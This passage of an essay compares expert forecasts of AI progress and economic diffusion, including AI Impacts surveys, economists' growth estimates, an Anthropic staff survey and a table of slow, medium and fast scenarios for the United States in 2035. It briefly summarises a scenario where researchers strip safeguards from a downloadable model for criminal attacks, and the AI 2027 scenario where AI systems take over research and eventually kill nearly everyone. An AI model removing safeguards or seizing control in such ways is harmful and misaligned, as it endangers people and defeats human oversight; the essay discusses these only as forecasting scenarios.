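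A bolder forecast is that driverless taxis will make 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030. They made 0.27% in late 2024, so their share would have to double about once a year for six years.

### Two dates for full automation

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, and the median date for every occupation was 2116. Both dates concern what machines could do, so the 69 years between them do not measure how long researchers expect AI to take to spread. Sarma and colleagues suggest otherwise by describing the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

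But the survey asked when machines could do every occupation, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. If respondents followed that instruction, none of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts reflects the time diffusion takes. There should be almost no gap, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do all of a nurse's tasks could do a nurse's job.

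Wording has a large effect on the answers. Asking for the forecast in a different form shifts it by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind things that people don't think of as tasks, such as taking responsibility for a patient. Some respondents probably thought about adoption despite the instruction, but nobody has measured how many.

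The newer survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, puts the dates at 2042 and 2098. Its authors don't know why the gap is still 56 years, Portfolio reports, but think that definitions and wording may explain part of it. In the 2022 survey the gap was more than a century. If it measured how long researchers expect AI to take to spread, their estimate would have halved in about two and a half years. The gap is therefore better evidence that such answers are unstable than of how long diffusion will take.

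The direction of the change is more informative. The date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, so the wait researchers expected fell from 45 years to 18. The latest answers were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

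Newspapers and reports usually quote only the earlier date, which comes from the question about tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that this answer was far more widely reported than the one about occupations, and proposed a single estimate that combines them. That would prevent people from picking the date they prefer, but it would average two answers that should have been the same.

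### Why economists expect capable AI and ordinary growth

Karger and colleagues asked the same people about AI's abilities and about the economy. They described three levels of progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counts as having an ability only if it performs as cheaply and reliably as people.

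The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Most therefore expected large advances within five years, yet they forecast growth of only 2.5% a year. Most official and private forecasts are close to 2%, so the economists expect only a small gain.

Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and the personal computer did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none has.

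AI could become capable of far more work than it is used for. If the trend in Mertens and colleagues' forecast holds, AI will succeed at about nine in ten text-based tasks by 2030, when the economists expect it to help with a tenth of work hours. But "success" means work of minimally sufficient quality, and many jobs need better than that. The study also covers only tasks that a language model could attempt.

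The economists' answers for the rapid scenario are harder to accept. They expected growth of just 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, nearly two decades after AI had overtaken people at most tasks, including physical ones. In GATE, growth passes 30% a year well before AI can do everything. The gap is partly because the economists expected fewer people to work, so output grows more slowly than output per hour. To explain the rest, barriers would have to last for about 20 years after machines had become as cheap and reliable as workers. The economists may have good reasons to expect such barriers, or they may have stayed too close to past growth rates. They were also far from certain, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in that scenario.

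Economic growth also doesn't measure everything people would gain. In another survey of its panel, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. Experts expected 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Preventing a million deaths a year in poor countries would barely change world GDP.

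### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that economic forecasts differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in long-run forecasts came from each source of disagreement and reached the opposite conclusion.

Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts differ more because they disagree about how fast the economy would grow with rapid AI progress than because they disagree about how likely that progress is. In an invented example, two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 20%, so their overall forecasts differ by only 0.11 percentage points. Two others both give it a 15% chance, but one expects growth of 3% in that case and the other 6%,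 which makes their forecasts differ by 0.45 points.

This result is weakest for the 2050 forecasts. The three scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so economists who agreed on the scenario could still imagine very different AI in 2050. The method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found some support for Cunningham's view when they compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the study. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. But people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups. The groups seem to disagree more about what AI will do than about how that would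 affect unemployment.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because staff at an AI company may disagree with the public mainly about what AI can do, while economists disagree with one another mainly about its effects. Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in capable AI and work in the kind of job where it currently helps most. Among the staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

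### The year 2035 at three speeds

None of these surveys covers economic conditions in 2035, so the table below gives estimates. The slow and medium columns are linear interpolations between the economists' forecasts for about 2030 and 2050. The slow column uses their overall expectations, and the medium column uses their forecasts for rapid AI progress, in which very capable AI still changes the economy gradually. The fast column is an illustration and is higher than any survey median. It assumes that output doubles in four years and that AI's electricity use doubles every two years after 2030.

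| The United States in 2035 | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year | 3.4% a year | 19% a year |
| Adults working or looking for work (62.6% in early 2025) | 60% | 58% | Possibly below 45% |
| Work hours with help from AI | 18% | 34% | Most |
| AI's share of electricity (1% in 2024) | 5% | 9% | About 40% of 2030 consumption |
| Time to adapt | Decades | About five to ten years | One or two years |
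| Limits that hold | Reorganisation, checking and regulation | Robots, chips, power and construction | None for long |

The speed will also vary between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. American offices could be in the medium scenario in 2035 while many poorer countries are still in the slow one.

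**Slow diffusion.** In 2035 most office workers use AI, but for less than a fifth of their hours, and a person still checks any important work. Fewer adults work than today, largely because the population is older. Retraining programmes that take three to ten years to set up would still be ready in time to help many people.

The closest published scenario is "Plateau", one of five in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The five differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. In "Plateau", which runs only to 2029, developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and firms need years for custom software, security reviews and staff training. Each scenario has two endings, and in the better one for "Plateau", doctors have time to learn when to distrust an AI diagnosis.

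The other ending shows why slow adoption isn't necessarily safe. A company publishes a powerful model that anyone can download, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards. Criminals then use it to attack shops, logistics firms and local governments, and smaller companies with unprotected systems suffer most.

The biggest technology companies planned to invest about 75% more in 2026 than in 2025, which contradicts the part of "Plateau" where funding for large data centres dries up in 2026. Diffusion could still be slow with ample funding and better models, but only if organisations remain slow to adopt them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

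**Medium diffusion.** In this scenario, AI systems fit themselves into offices, as Patel predicts, but shortages of equipment and people still delay their use in factories, hospitals and building sites. The economy grows by 3.4% a year, close to the American rate of about 4% during the post-war boom. After ten years, it is 9% larger than it would have been with 2.5% growth.

In this scenario, about 6 million fewer Americans are in the labour force than with slow diffusion. The economists expect job growth to come mainly from care and other services, employing 57% of the labour force by 2050, up from 46%. Governments have time to respond, but they have to start new programmes before the job losses are obvious in the statistics.

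CFG's "Big AI" scenario is similarly mixed. AI agents do long tasks in programming, finance and drug research, but they make enough mistakes that people still supervise them. A few companies control the best agents and the computing power behind them. There might therefore be large gains and enough time to adjust, but governments and other firms might lose bargaining power to those companies.

The best-known scenario of fast diffusion is AI 2027, which Scott Alexander and his co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and far exceed human ability by the end of that year. In one ending, companies and governments race ahead, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down long enough to make the systems trustworthy, and a small group of people controls them.

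In early 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted speed, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around spring 2029. This is a rough extrapolation from one year, and it assumes a constant rate of progress, which wouldn't hold if AI sped up its own research.

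A delay of that length would still leave six years before 2035, but the authors' own median dates for strong AGI were later, between 2030 and 2035. The author whose median was 2035 sees about an even chance that strong AGI won't exist by then, let alone have transformed the economy.

Physical limits are a larger obstacle to reaching the fast column by 2035. New transmission lines take four to eight years, so a line planned from 2030 might open between 2034 and 2038. To supply AI with the equivalent of 40% of the country's electricity, companies would have to finish such projects much faster than usual, use on-site power on a very large scale, or get far more work from each unit of energy. Robots would also have to be good enough to do much of the building, and regulators would have to approve projects almost as fast as companies applied. If any of these conditions were not met, growth would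 probably fall back towards the medium column, even if every office used AGI.

If none of them failed, governments would have very little time to prepare support for people who lost their jobs. A new payment system takes one to three years to introduce, and after three years of 19% annual growth the economy would be about 70% larger. Governments could afford generous payments by then, but many people would have needed them before they started.
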